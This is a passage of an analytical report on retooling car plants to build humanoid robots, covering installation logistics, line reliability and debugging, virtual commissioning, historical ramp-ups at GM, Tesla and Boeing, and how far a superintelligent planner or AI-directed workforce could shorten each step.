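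At 500 robots a week, however, 75 machines would be enough. Designing around the queue therefore helps much more with making the first thousand robots than with reaching planned output. Retooling ends only when the plant sustains that output, so most of the benefit is indirect. Engineers can find faults in the robot and the assembly line months earlier, while toolmakers are still finishing the permanent tools. A design change may still mean scrapping a nearly finished mould.

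Gears, bearings and roller screws have the fewest workarounds. Makers usually harden the steel and then grind it to give these parts hard, precise surfaces. A soft or printed gear may work in a demonstration but wear out within weeks in a working hand. The planner would have to secure grinding capacity or choose joints that need fewer gears, since reducers are already scarce. Seisanzai Japan's *Japan machine tool market 2025* (2026) reports that Japan's output of computer-controlled grinding machines fell by 7.3% in 2025 while its output of machining centres rose by 15.4%, so the makers of grinders may have entered the 2026 boom with some spare capacity for the first buyers.

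## Removing old lines and installing new ones

In a well-planned conversion, the old line shuts down shortly before the first new machines arrive, because stopping it much earlier would only lose output. Crews then remove the old equipment, prepare the floor, power and pipes, and install the new line. Nearly all of this is physical work, so a superintelligent planner would have to save time by arranging it better.

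### The order of work

| Step | What usually sets the pace |
|---|---|
| Strip-out | Doors, cranes and lorries to take the old equipment away |
| Floors and foundations | Digging, then waiting for concrete to harden |
| Power, air, water and data | Electricians, pipefitters and delivery of electrical equipment |
| Delivery and rigging (moving heavy machines into place) | Freight, crane access and the order of arrival |
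| Anchoring and levelling | Skilled fitters |
| Wiring | Electricians and room for them to work |
| Safety sign-off | Tests on the installed machines and inspectors' visits |

Before anyone lifts out a machine, electricians disconnect it and fitters drain its oil and shut off its gas and compressed air. After that, the pace depends mainly on how fast crews can get equipment out of the door. Ford removed 25,000 tons of equipment from its Louisville plant, according to Goodlede's *Kentucky factory that built gas cars for 70 years is now EV-only*. At 20 tons a load, that is 1,250 lorry loads. If a lorry leaves every half hour, the job takes 26 days working nonstop, or 78 eight-hour days. A second loading door would halve that time if the crews inside could keep up.

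The old machines leave pits, trenches and cut-off bolts in the floor. Light assembly stations can stand on a repaired floor, but a heavy press needs its own foundation. At Tesla's second robot factory, in Texas, builders were preparing reinforced foundations for four giant die-casting presses in November, according to *На заводе по выпуску роботов Tesla Optimus устанавливают гигантские прессы Giga Press* (2026).

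The concrete then has to harden. A standard formula for ordinary concrete gives its strength after t days as a fraction of its strength after 28 days:

strength = t / (4 + 0.85t)

This gives 46% after three days, 70% after a week and 88% after two weeks. Concrete at 35°C hardens roughly twice as fast as at 20°C, and the special cements that crews use to repair runways can carry traffic within hours. These cements cost more and leave workers less time to level the floor. A planner could also schedule the foundations for the heaviest machines first, so that they harden while crews work elsewhere. At Louisville, the new concrete covered less than 8% of the plant's 3 million square feet, so work in most of the plant didn't have to wait for it.

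Riggers have to install machines in the right order because one machine can block the way to the space behind it. If a press for the far end of the hall arrives two weeks late, they must either keep a path clear for it or stop work. Ships take roughly two weeks to cross the Pacific. Aircraft take a day or two, but can't carry the largest machines. On American roads, a load wider than about 2.6 metres needs a special permit, so some machines arrive in pieces.

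Before people can work near a robot, engineers have to check its guards and emergency stops. One common safeguard is a light curtain, an optical barrier that stops the robot when someone crosses it. The curtain must be far enough away that the robot stops before the person reaches the robot. Engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, so a robot that takes half a second to stop needs a curtain at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for the person's reach. A planner can calculate this distance in advance, but someone has to measure the stopping time on the installed robot, with its real gripper and load.

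### Power equipment and permits

A converted plant already has a grid connection, so its owner avoids one of the longest waits in building a new factory. Car plants use a lot of power for welding and paint ovens, and a robot line in the same hall may not need more power. The new line will still need some transformers and switchgear (the cabinets of circuit breakers that distribute power) in new places. In recent years American buyers have often waited about a year for switchgear and two years or more for large transformers.

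A single owner could avoid much of this wait by reusing the old line's electrical equipment, designing the new line around it, or buying a unit from a postponed project. If hundreds of plants converted at once, few would find a spare unit.

Local officials may also have to approve the building work, wiring and fire protection. If a project needs ten inspections in sequence and each takes five working days to arrange, crews lose ten weeks. *Rapid Construction Techniques*, Vernon's 2023 essay on building houses with robots, suggests stationing an inspector with each crew or having inspectors watch live video from the site. Either change would remove most of the waiting without skipping any inspections, but the city would have to agree.

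Air-pollution permits can take longer. American federal law gives regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source of pollution. A car maker adding a large paint shop might need such a permit. A robot maker might avoid needing one by using coloured plastic covers that need no paint.

### Tesla's conversion at Fremont

When Tesla announced the conversion in January 2026, it planned to start its first robot production line before the end of the year, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. It already had a pilot line for robots at Fremont, Dnistran notes. According to Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons*, Tesla told shareholders in October 2025 that it was installing its first Optimus production lines. But the hall was still full of car-making equipment then. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) repeated the claim in April, but also said that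 preparations for the first large-scale robot factory would begin "shortly in Q2". The October claim therefore probably referred to the pilot line or to work elsewhere, and is poor evidence that installation in the hall began in 2025.

If crews began the 46-day strip-out as soon as the last cars left in May, they finished between mid-June and 13 July, when Dnistran reported the result. Tesla hasn't said whether the 46 days include floor repairs or how many hours a day the crews worked.

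Most of the new line was in place by 21 October. That leaves 14 to 18 weeks for installation, or somewhat longer if crews began in one part of the hall while others were still clearing the rest. Machine-tool builders had a backlog, so Tesla could hardly have filled the hall so quickly if it had waited until May to order the machines.

In July, Musk warned investors that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to make in volume because every part was new, according to a transcript published by AllMind AI. cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) reports that Tesla was still changing parts of the design in October. Some changes may force crews to move or replace stations they have just installed, so the removal and installation work of 2026 may not be the last.

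In December the line was still far from its planned rate. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports that Tesla was building robots at Fremont and that Musk expected large-scale production in about a year. According to *Tesla Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, Tesla still hadn't published how many robots it had made, so outsiders can't tell how much of the installed line is working as intended.

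### Ford's conversions at Louisville and Oakville

Denain and Rivière's figure of 8 to 10 months for converting Ford's Louisville plant must have been a plan or a forecast, because Ford hadn't finished the conversion when they gave it in April 2026. The overhaul began only in late 2025, according to Jalopnik's *Where Will The Ford Fathom Be Built?*, so by April it could have lasted no more than about seven months.

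Ford has since taken longer. In September, at least eight months after the overhaul began, it was still installing the new production system (RTTNews, *Ford Plans To Invest $1 Bln For New Paint Shop*, 2026). Even the prototypes are not due until early 2027, 13 to 15 months after December 2025.

Ford did much of the planning before the shutdown, and had announced the truck's platform and new assembly method in August 2025. The plant will have three lines instead of one long conveyor. They will build the truck's front, its rear, and its middle with the battery and seats, then meet for final assembly. Goodlede gives an expected saving of 15% in assembly time. Ford probably had to remove more of the old line for this layout than it would have for a conventional model change, but crews may be able to install and test the three new lines separately.

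Ford's plant in Oakville, Ontario, took longer to retool. Ford announced in July 2024 that it would build large pickups there and reopened the plant about 28 months later, in November 2026. Head Topics' *Ford Oakville plant reopens to build Super Duty trucks after $5-billion retool* reports that Ford emptied the old plant before installing new equipment and built a stamping plant on vacant land beside it. Construction took two years. The first trucks shipped two weeks early, so the project's length was mostly Ford's choice rather than the result of unexpected delays.

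Denain and Rivière's general range of 6 to 10 months may still be reasonable for the time between closing an American plant and restarting it. Tesla restarted slightly faster, in at most five and a half months, though at a very low rate of output. But Louisville no longer supports the range, and work at Oakville lasted more than 20 months. None of the three plants is yet evidence that a full conversion, from decision to planned output, can be done within ten months.

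### Sequencing and off-site assembly

Suppose crews divide a hall into ten zones, and five trades have to work in each zone in turn, starting with demolition and ending with wiring. Each trade needs a week per zone. If every trade finishes the whole hall before the next one starts, the job takes 50 weeks. If the next trade follows one zone behind, the time for z zones and m trades is

(z + m − 1) × time per zone

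which here is 14 weeks. Dividing the hall into 20 smaller zones, each needing half a week per trade, reduces it to 12.

Good builders already work this way, so recent conversions have probably already achieved some of the gain. The work stalls when one trade falls behind, because the crews behind it have to stop. A superintelligent planner that watched the work through cameras could send the waiting crews to another zone within minutes and reorder deliveries to match. It could also use a 3D model to find clashes before installation, such as a cable tray in the path of a robot arm.

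Better coordination would also help individual workers. Random checks of construction workers often find that they spend less than half of the day on direct work. They spend the rest waiting, walking, looking for materials and working out what to do. If the share of direct work rose from 40% to 60%, a crew would finish in two-thirds of the time.

Speed can also require more idle workers. Vernon describes a competition in which a team built a house in under three hours. The team had planned the job for months, and many members stood and watched until it was time for their few minutes of work. He estimates that an ordinary house needs 1,500 to 5,000 hours of labour. His solution is 100 robots that can switch instantly from carpentry to plumbing, which would provide 2,400 hours of labour in a day. People under AI direction could switch between simple tasks such as carrying, bolting and labelling,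 but much electrical work and heavy lifting requires licences and practice.

Crews can do some of the work before the shutdown begins. If an equipment maker mounts a robot, its controller and its guards on one steel base, the tested cell can ship without being taken apart. The crew at the plant only has to bolt down the base and plug it in. If a line has 20,000 electrical connections and each takes three minutes to make and check, the wiring takes 1,000 hours of work. Doing 90% of it off site would leave 100 hours of work for the shutdown.

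An owner with spare land can build a replacement next to the old equipment. Ford is planning a $1 billion paint shop at its Kentucky Truck plant, where a vehicle leaves the line every 45 seconds. RTTNews reports that the new shop will replace the existing one. Ford can presumably keep using the old shop until the new one works, which would avoid most of the shutdown but require more space and money.

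### Working round the clock

A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so working around the clock could finish the job at most 4.2 times faster. To get near that limit, an owner needs more than four crews working in shifts. Asking one crew to work longer hours is much less effective. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, concluded in 1980 that a crew working 60 hours a week for more than about two months gets less done in total than it would have on 40-hour weeks. Tired workers slow down, make mistakes and have more accidents.

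Adding people to the same shift has its own limit, because they get in each other's way. The Mechanical Contractors Association of America suggests allowing for a productivity loss of 10% to 30% when several trades share a space. These allowances are a rough guide, because they come from contractors' experience rather than controlled measurements.

Suppose that each person in a work area reduces everyone's output by 1%. A crew of n people then does as much work as

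n × (1 − n/100)

people who have the space to themselves. A crew of 25 does the work of about 19, and a crew of 50 does the work of 25. Adding more people after that reduces the total. But 50 people in two shifts of 25 do the work of 37.5, half as much again as they would together. An owner in a hurry should therefore fill the empty shifts before crowding the existing ones.

How much time these methods could save depends on how many hours crews already work. Suppose a shutdown lasts 24 weeks, about the longest that Fremont's can have been, with 18 weeks of crew work, three weeks of concrete hardening, and three weeks of waiting for deliveries and inspections. A superintelligent planner cuts crew work by a third, and hardening and waiting to a week each. The owner also moves to nonstop work, which makes crews 20% less productive per hour than on a normal day shift. The other starting point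 in the table is a site that already works 120 hours a week and already has that productivity loss.

| Weeks spent on | Original plan | Nonstop, starting from 40 hours a week | Nonstop, starting from 120 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew work | 18 | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| Hardening concrete | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 5.6 | 10.6 |

The shutdown becomes 4.3 times shorter in one case and 2.3 times shorter in the other. Better planning without any extra hours would shorten it to 14 weeks in both cases, a factor of 1.7. The rest of the gain comes from hiring enough people to work nights and weekends, which a rich owner could do without superintelligence. If many owners did this at once, they would compete for the same riggers and electricians.

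## Debugging the line and reaching full output

By the time crews finish installing a line, the equipment makers have usually tested each machine on its own, but the line may still stop every few minutes. Those tests use good sample parts that an engineer has placed carefully, whereas on the line each machine has to take whatever the previous station delivers. If three stations in a row can each place a part 0.1 mm out, the fourth may receive one that is 0.3 mm out, and its gripper misses. All four machines meet their specifications, so engineers have to look for the fault in how they work together.

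### Why small stoppages add up

A station that works 99% of the time is down for about 14 minutes a day. A hundred such stations have 24 hours of stoppages a day between them. Some of these overlap, so the line does run, but if there is no room for parts to wait between stations, one failure stops everything. If the stations fail independently, the share of the time that all 100 are working is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

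Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, uses the more common assumption that a machine can fail only while it is working, so the other stations don't break down during a stoppage. The line's availability is then

1 / (1 + the sum over all stations of downtime/working time)

which gives 50% for the same 100 stations.

| Each station works | Line runs, if stations can fail at any time | Line runs, if they fail only while working |
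|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.6% | 16% |
| 99% | 37% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 91% |

On either assumption, a line that runs 90% of the time needs stations that work about 99.9% of the time, which allows each station about a minute and a half of downtime a day. If the stations start at 95%, engineers have to cut each one's downtime fiftyfold.

Defects compound in the same way. If each of 100 steps spoils one robot in 200, only 61% of robots finish without a fault.

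### Buffers and parallel lines

A buffer is a space between two stations where parts can wait. When a station stops, the one after it can keep working on parts from the buffer between them, and the one before it can keep working until the buffer it feeds is full. Gershwin's notes show that a line with unlimited buffers runs at the average rate of its slowest station.

Real buffers are small, and how much they help depends on how long the stoppages last. Blumenfeld and Li (2005), in *An Analytical Formula for Throughput of a Production Line with Identical Stations*, simulated lines of up to 20 stations for General Motors' research centre. Each station could finish 60 jobs an hour and was available 91% of the time. They compared two-minute stops after an average of 20 minutes' work with 20-minute stops after 200 minutes' work. For 20 stations, the line's hourly output was:

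| Jobs each buffer can hold | Short, frequent stops | Long, rare stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 38 | 25 |
| 10 | 51 | 36 |
| 20 | 53 | 41 |
| Unlimited | 55 | 55 |

The first and last rows come from formulas instead of simulation. A ten-job buffer holds ten minutes of work, which is more than enough for a two-minute stop but covers only half of a 20-minute one.

Faster diagnosis would increase output with or without buffers. Suppose technicians spend 15 minutes of each 20-minute stop finding the cause, and an AI system could find it immediately. Without buffers, output would double from 20 jobs an hour to 40. With ten-job buffers, it would rise from 38 to 56, according to the formula in Blumenfeld and Li. The gain is 18 jobs an hour rather than 20 because the buffers were already covering part of each stop.

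Buffers also take up floor space and delay the discovery of defects. A line of 100 stations with ten-job buffers has room for 990 unfinished robots between stations. If the buffers are half full and only the final test can reveal a mistake made at the first station, workers will repeat it on about 500 more robots before anyone sees it. During debugging, engineers may prefer small buffers and frequent inspections, even though the line will stop more often.

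Another option is to run shorter lines side by side, which *Designing Productive Manufacturing Systems without Buffers* proposes as a substitute for buffers. The owner could split the 100-station line, which ran 37% of the time, into two lines of 50, with each station doing twice as much work at half the pace. Each line would run 0.99^50, or 61%, of the time, so total output would rise by nearly two-thirds. But every station would need the tools for two jobs. A superintelligent planner could compare thousands of such layouts before anyone ordered equipment, but its estimates would depend on failure rates that nobody had yet measured.

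### The debugging loop

Engineers debug a line by running it, noticing a fault, finding the cause, changing something and running it again. Bohn and Lapré, in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, describe a similar cycle of planning, setting up, running and analysing an experiment. Faster thinking would shorten only some of the steps:

| Step | Main kind of time | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
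| Run the line | Physical | Cycle time and how rarely the fault occurs |
| Notice the fault | Physical or cognitive | Whether a sensor or inspection can detect it |
| Find the cause | Cognitive, with some tests | Knowledge of the machines and the quality of the data |
| Make the change | Either | Minutes for new code, weeks for a new mould |
| Run the line again | Physical | How many units it takes to tell a real improvement from luck |

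Suppose a new line has 200 faults, and engineers have to clear them one at a time because each stops the line before the next can appear. Each fault takes four hours to diagnose, two to correct and one to confirm, so clearing them all takes 1,400 hours, or just over eight weeks of nonstop work. Instant diagnosis would cut this to 600 hours, making the job 2.3 times faster. If a planner also prevented three-quarters of the faults before installation, clearing the other 50 would take 150 hours, making the job about nine times faster overall.

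Choosing a better test can save more time than analysing the results faster. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a chip with 30 layers, each of which takes two days to make. Engineers who want to test a change to the tenth layer need 60 days if they start a new batch and wait for finished chips. Using a batch that already has nine layers saves 18 days. If they can also measure the effect on the tenth layer directly, they need only a few days in total. On a robot line, engineers could test a hand as it leaves its own cell instead of waiting for a complete robot. They would still have to check finished robots later, because a change that helps the hand might cause trouble in the arm.

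### Rare faults

Confirming a repair takes longer when the fault is rare. If a gripper drops one part in 50, about 150 clean cycles give 95% confidence that a change has reduced the problem. At 30 seconds a cycle, that takes 75 minutes. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cycles, the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean cycles, or more than ten days of continuous running.

Such faults add up on a line with many stations. Suppose each of 100 stations has one fault that occurs once in 10,000 cycles and stops the line for ten minutes, or 20 cycles. Each fault stops the line for only 0.2% of its working time, but together they reduce output to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%, of its potential.

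A slow ramp-up also delays learning. A line that makes 500 robots a week takes more than a year to make 30,000, while one that makes 20,000 a week takes about ten days. Engineers can learn faster by running stations without robots, but empty runs leave out the variation between real parts. They can also look for near misses. If a camera shows a gripper closing a little later each day, engineers may be able to predict the first dropped part and prevent it. A superintelligent system that monitored every machine would probably be very good at this, provided the fault developed gradually and some sensor could detect it.

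Telling whether a small improvement is real can be just as hard. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Bohn (1995) used the yields (the share of chips that work) of individual wafers from five chip plants to simulate experiments in which half of a batch received a new treatment. With 12 wafers in each half, engineers at four of the five plants would have overlooked a 3% improvement more than a fifth of the time.

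A 90% chance of recognising a 1% improvement would have required between 41 and 630 batches, depending on the plant and the age of its process. At 20 batches a week, that would take between two weeks and more than seven months. The worst plant needed 15 times as many batches as the best, mainly because its yields varied about four times as much. The number of batches needed rises roughly with the square of the variation, so halving the variation cuts the number to about a quarter.

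A superintelligent engineer could learn more from each batch by accounting for differences in temperature, material or machine settings. It might also propose changes that bring larger improvements, which are easier to detect. But its analysis could not identify a cause that no instrument had recorded. Chip-making is an unusually hard case, with hundreds of steps and about a thousand control variables. Many faults on an assembly line, such as a part that won't fit, are much easier to see.

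### Research on ramp-up

Experiments help a plant improve, but they use machine time that could go to making products. In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn model this choice mathematically. A new product often sells for a high price at first, so each lost unit is expensive. But an early improvement benefits all later production, so early experiments are also worth more. The model also includes a trade-off between speed and quality, because running the line faster causes more defects.

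Bohn and Lapré explain that, under some conditions, the best policy in the model is for the plant to spend all its time on experiments at first, then switch entirely to production. Real chip plants move more gradually. They start with experiments only, later limit them to a share such as 5% of production, and stop near the end of the process's life. A company that wants its first robots as soon as possible could therefore delay full output by making robots for sale when it should be testing the line.

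Yield matters most when a plant can't make more units to replace the bad ones. Bohn and Terwiesch, in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, use examples from hard-disk manufacturing to show that looking only at production costs can greatly understate the value of better yields during ramp-up. Suppose the slowest station on a robot line can handle 1,000 robots a week, and half of them work. Raising the yield to 60% gives the company 100 more robots a week to sell without adding a machine.

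Constant improvement can itself slow a ramp-up, because crews have to learn new settings before they have mastered the old ones. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) distinguishes between improving a process and learning to run it as written. A "copy-exactly" policy puts off changes so that the plant can concentrate on learning to run the existing process properly. A superintelligent planner might find a hundred improvements a day, but it would have to hold many of them back or test them on a separate line.

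A field study at Bekaert, a Belgian steel wire maker, shows how hard it is to transfer what people learn on one production line to another. Bohn and Lapré report that Lapré and Van Wassenhove followed productivity on four of the company's lines. Bekaert ran one of them as a learning laboratory inside a factory. The number of improvement projects completed there, each made up of several experiments, explained the line's rising productivity. Bekaert set up the other three lines to repeat this success, but people there struggled to learn from experiments and relied on ordinary experience instead.

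Results from Bekaert's central research laboratories were even less useful. On average, they slowed learning in the factories, because the small laboratory set-ups differed too much from full-scale production. An AI planner might handle such differences better by comparing detailed records from every line, but it would face the same problem if those records left out whatever made a line unusual.

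*An Exploratory Study of International Product Transfer and Production Ramp-Up* followed a hard-disk product from development in the United States to an overseas factory. It describes an industry shifting its focus from the launch date to the date of full-volume production. Robot makers also have reason to care about ramp-up, because a few demonstration robots add almost nothing to an industrial explosion.

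### Testing the controls on a simulated line

Virtual commissioning, or testing the control software on a model of the line, lets engineers start debugging before the line is built. Silicon Saxony's *Saxon machine manufacturers often do not yet take advantage of virtual commissioning* describes how engineers build the model from 3D drawings and rules for how each component behaves. A simulated sensor, for example, has a detection zone and responds when a part enters it.

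The software can then run through thousands of situations in which a mistake on the real line might break a machine. Engineers can check what happens if a part arrives late, a door opens or two robots reach for the same tray. hitech.at reports that one system manufacturer found a problem on the simulated line that it would otherwise have missed until commissioning. Its engineers rewrote the controller code and the robot program in advance, and met the customer's demand to halve the cycle time.

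Published estimates of the time saved come mostly from companies that sell the software. An integrator quoted in a Siemens customer reference says virtual commissioning and faster cycle times helped cut a customer's plant downtime from nine weeks to three. Siemens' *Simulation shortens real commissioning time up to 70%* advertises a similar maximum reduction for machine tools. Both are roughly threefold speed-ups, but they describe successful cases, and the customer's shutdown may have included other work.

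Independent measurements are difficult because a company commissions each line only once and can't know how long another method would have taken. *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006) gave two groups of control programmers the same plant and had only one group use virtual commissioning. This is a fairer comparison than a customer's before-and-after figures, but programming one plant in an experiment is much simpler than debugging a hundred stations from different suppliers.

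Engineers achieve a threefold saving in commissioning time by doing much of the work earlier, while toolmakers are still building the machines. They also have to build the model, so their total work doesn't fall to a third. An owner in a hurry cares mainly about moving the work off the critical path. A superintelligent planner could build the model faster and try many more situations, so it should find nearly all the faults that the model can reproduce.

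### The gap between simulation and real equipment

Real machines have faults that a simulation may not include. An oily part slips, a cable stiffens in the cold, or a camera misreads a shiny surface. According to hitech.at, a system manufacturer also usually doesn't have prototypes of all the products its line will handle, so trials with real products happen near the end of commissioning. When a factory converts from cars to robots, engineers may still be changing those products.

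Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived as AI transforms the factory* (2026) notes that simulations of robots used to fail when the lighting or the shape of an object changed. Large AI models trained on data from cameras and sensors may narrow the gap. In January 2026 Siemens said it would work with Nvidia on an AI tool for building digital twins. Hitachi has introduced a system that analyses data from across a factory and can change how the factory operates. These announcements show where the industry is investing, but they don't measure how much faster engineers can debug a new line.

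Pooling data from many factories could help most with rare faults. Siemens agreed in September 2025 to train AI models on anonymised data from German machine makers. A fault that occurs in a gripper once in a million cycles would appear about once a year on a station with a 30-second cycle. Across 1,000 similar grippers, it would appear about three times a day. An AI system could learn to recognise the fault from other factories' data before a new line started. The system would have no such data for a custom fixture that holds a new robot's finger.

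AI can also improve a simulation once the real line is running. It can compare each machine's predicted and measured movements, correct the simulation, and use it to test possible repairs. This would remove much of the trial and error from debugging. The language models tested in *PLCWorld* had no such feedback, so their low scores on hard tasks don't show how well they would do with it.

### General Motors' automated factories

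In the 1980s General Motors (GM) tried to catch up with Japanese rivals by replacing workers with robots. The Economist describes GM's "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, which chairman Roger Smith wanted to run without people. The robots couldn't tell car models apart, fit bumpers or paint properly. Costs went far over budget, and GM eventually closed the factory.

GM also heavily automated its Detroit-Hamtramck car plant. AD&P's *GM Detroit-Hamtramck slow start but gaining speed* dates the plant's pilot production to 1984 and volume production to 1986. GM had a simpler alternative at NUMMI, a joint venture in which Toyota managed an old GM plant in Fremont, California. University of Texas' *Failure Reasons* contrasts the two plants. Toyota's managers organised NUMMI's workers into teams with simpler job classifications and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a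 problem, rather than filling the plant with new technology.

Better planning could have prevented much of this failure. GM could have built one bumper station and tried it on several car models before ordering a whole factory. A planner could also have calculated that a long line of unreliable stations would rarely run, and kept people at the stations where robots performed badly. The planner probably couldn't have listed every way a robot of that period might misplace a bumper, but it could have seen without such a list that the plan was too risky.

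In the late 1980s, GM began a programme that applied this kind of calculation to live factory data to predict output, find bottlenecks and decide where buffers would help most. *General Motors Increases Its Production Throughput* credits the programme with more than $2.1 billion in savings, along with higher revenue, across more than 30 vehicle plants in ten countries. Much of the benefit came from existing plants, so better analysis can also help long after a line has started.

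### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla repeated part of GM's mistake 30 years later. It began producing the Model 3 in July 2017 and aimed to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year. It made only 260 in the first three months and didn't reach 5,000 in a week until the end of June 2018.

The worst early bottleneck was the automated line for battery modules at Tesla's factory in Nevada. Tesla had to redesign part of the line and rewrite its software after a contractor's version failed. At Fremont, Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors because it caused so much trouble. Musk admitted in April 2018 that excessive automation was his mistake. In June the company added another assembly line in a large tent outside the Fremont factory and relied more on human workers.

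One robot was meant to place soft fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. It kept failing to pick them up, and engineers spent a long time trying to improve it. Musk later said that one team thought the mats reduced noise, while another thought they protected against fire. Engineers recorded the sound in cars with and without the mats, found no difference, and removed them, which eliminated the robot's task.

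Better planning would have prevented the trouble with the mats, since someone could have asked what they were for before designing a robot to handle them. A good simulation should also have exposed many of the conveyor and software problems, but it would have been less reliable at predicting how soft material slips from a gripper or how thousands of slightly different battery parts behave at full speed. A superintelligent planner would have needed real trials to find those faults, though it could have run them on one station months earlier and switched to human workers if they failed.

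The Model 3 took about 12 months to go from first production to 5,000 cars in a week, and Tesla's original plan allowed about six. If better planning had let Tesla meet that schedule, this part of the ramp-up would have taken half as long. The gain could have been larger if a simpler design had avoided most of the debugging, or smaller if Tesla's original target was never realistic.

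## Hiring and training the workforce

A converted plant needs people to run the new line, repair it and make its tools. Scaling up from existing factories, Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making ten million humanoid robots a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. At the same ratio, Tesla's line at Fremont, designed for a million robots a year, would need 4,000 to 12,000. Superintelligent AI could tutor each of them individually. How much sooner the plant would reach full output depends on which workers are scarce and which skills they can learn only on the job.

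### Training times

| Task | Typical time | Overlap with construction |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Weeks to months | Yes, if hiring starts early |
| Basic training of assembly workers | A few days of induction, then days or weeks at one station | Mostly, on a pilot line or with sample parts |
| Electricians and toolmakers | Apprenticeships of 4 to 5 years in the United States | Too long, so plants hire qualified people |
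| Controls technicians | 2 years of college, or a German apprenticeship of 3.5 years | Too long, but a course on a new robot takes about a week |
| Practice at full speed | Weeks to months | No, because people need the finished line |

Suppose a plant needs 6,000 people, hires 200 a week and trains each for six weeks. It has to start hiring 36 weeks before the line opens. If construction takes a year, as Denain and Rivière assume for a new plant, there are 16 weeks to spare, so faster training wouldn't open the plant sooner.

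The United States began training people for war production before many of the jobs existed. According to the Social Security Administration, Congress provided $15 million in June 1940 to open vocational schools for short summer courses in defence trades. Training Within Industry's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant* reports that the Wright Corporation's main factory in New Jersey grew from 2,900 workers in 1936 to 18,000 about five years later, while the company was also planning a new plant.

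Skilled trades are harder to expand because an apprenticeship lasts longer than the conversion. One plant can hire toolmakers from other firms, but a hundred plants converting at once would mostly take them from each other. Employers can partly ease the shortage by splitting a trade into narrower jobs, since one operation takes far less time to learn than a whole trade. When American industry was short of 350 lens grinders, trainers cut the time needed to teach the job from sixty months to less than four, according to AllAboutLean.

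### The learning curve

Even trained workers are slow at first. In 1936 T. P. Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs showing that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell steadily as the factory built more of them. On an 80% learning curve, each doubling of total output cuts the labour per unit by 20%. If the first unit takes h₁ hours, the nth takes

hₙ = h₁ × n^(−0.322)

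where −0.322 is the base-2 logarithm of 0.8. The second unit takes 80% as long as the first, the fourth 64% and the 100th about 23%. The gains come quickly at first because early doublings need few units. Going from the 100th robot to the 200th saves the same proportion as going from the 100,000th to the 200,000th.

Defects can follow a similar curve. NBER's *Learning by Doing* (2012) summarises a study of a car plant where average defect rates halved with every tenfold rise in total output, or fell by about 19% per doubling.

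Practice by individual workers explains only part of the learning curve. Jovanovic (1995) puts the gains at a few percent for some tasks that people do alone and as much as tenfold for group work such as building airframes. Jovanovic also warns that some apparent learning comes from spending on training, extra engineers and new equipment when production starts. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) found that workers at a car plant were an important channel for learning but didn't retain most of the knowledge themselves. The plant had its own systems for measuring and improving productivity.

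### How Boeing learned to build bombers

The best-documented case is the B-17 bomber, which Boeing built at its Plant No. 2 in Seattle. Mishina reports in *Learning by New Experiences* that each airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. Over the whole programme, labour per airframe fell by about 28% with each doubling of total output, compared with 20% on an 80% learning curve.

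Worker experience can't explain the improvement, because the plant kept losing its experienced workers. Many of the original craftsmen joined the armed forces or became supervisors. Boeing employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, and the plant reached its peak efficiency with a workforce made up largely of people with only a year or two of factory experience. New machinery can't explain it either, because almost all the equipment was in place by the end of 1942. Boeing had designed the plant for 75 airframes a month, and the plant delivered 362 in March 1944.

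Mishina attributes most of the gain to better organisation. Boeing used templates and illustrated instructions to prevent mistakes, so parts fitted together with less rework. It also divided the aircraft into more sections so that more people could work on it at once. Airframes spent an average of 1.48 months in the plant in late 1942 but only 0.48 months in 1944. By Little's law, building 362 a month with the late-1942 average would have required room for about 536 unfinished aircraft instead of 174.

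Much of the work was coordination, which a superintelligent planner could do from the first day. Boeing's production planning and control staff grew from 200 in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, though the later figure includes people working on another bomber.

But the planner might not know in advance everything Boeing learned. In Mishina's statistical analysis, the highest monthly output the plant had achieved explained labour hours better than the total number of aircraft built. Hours rose when Boeing cut production, even though it was still gaining experience. Mishina concludes that the plant learned by pushing output to new levels, which exposed new problems. However, the evidence comes from one plant, and the switch to the other bomber may have disrupted its last months of production.

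Speeding up production can lower quality. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that American shipyards achieved part of their wartime productivity gains by reducing quality. Thompson's (1997) draft measured quality at one large yard, Calship, by the probability that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. A planner that judged a robot line by labour hours alone could likewise mistake a drop in quality for a gain in productivity.

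### The case for AI-directed labour

AI 2027 imagines special economic zones where governments waive red tape and people who have lost their jobs to AI work for very high pay. A superintelligence called Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, directing every detail of factory construction. This helps because the designs are far more advanced than anything the workers know.

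Forethought describes how this might work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them as they worked. It would also use the recordings to improve the whole process and adjust the plan when one group fell behind. Forethought estimates the possible gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
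| Better-run organisations | 3× | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm |
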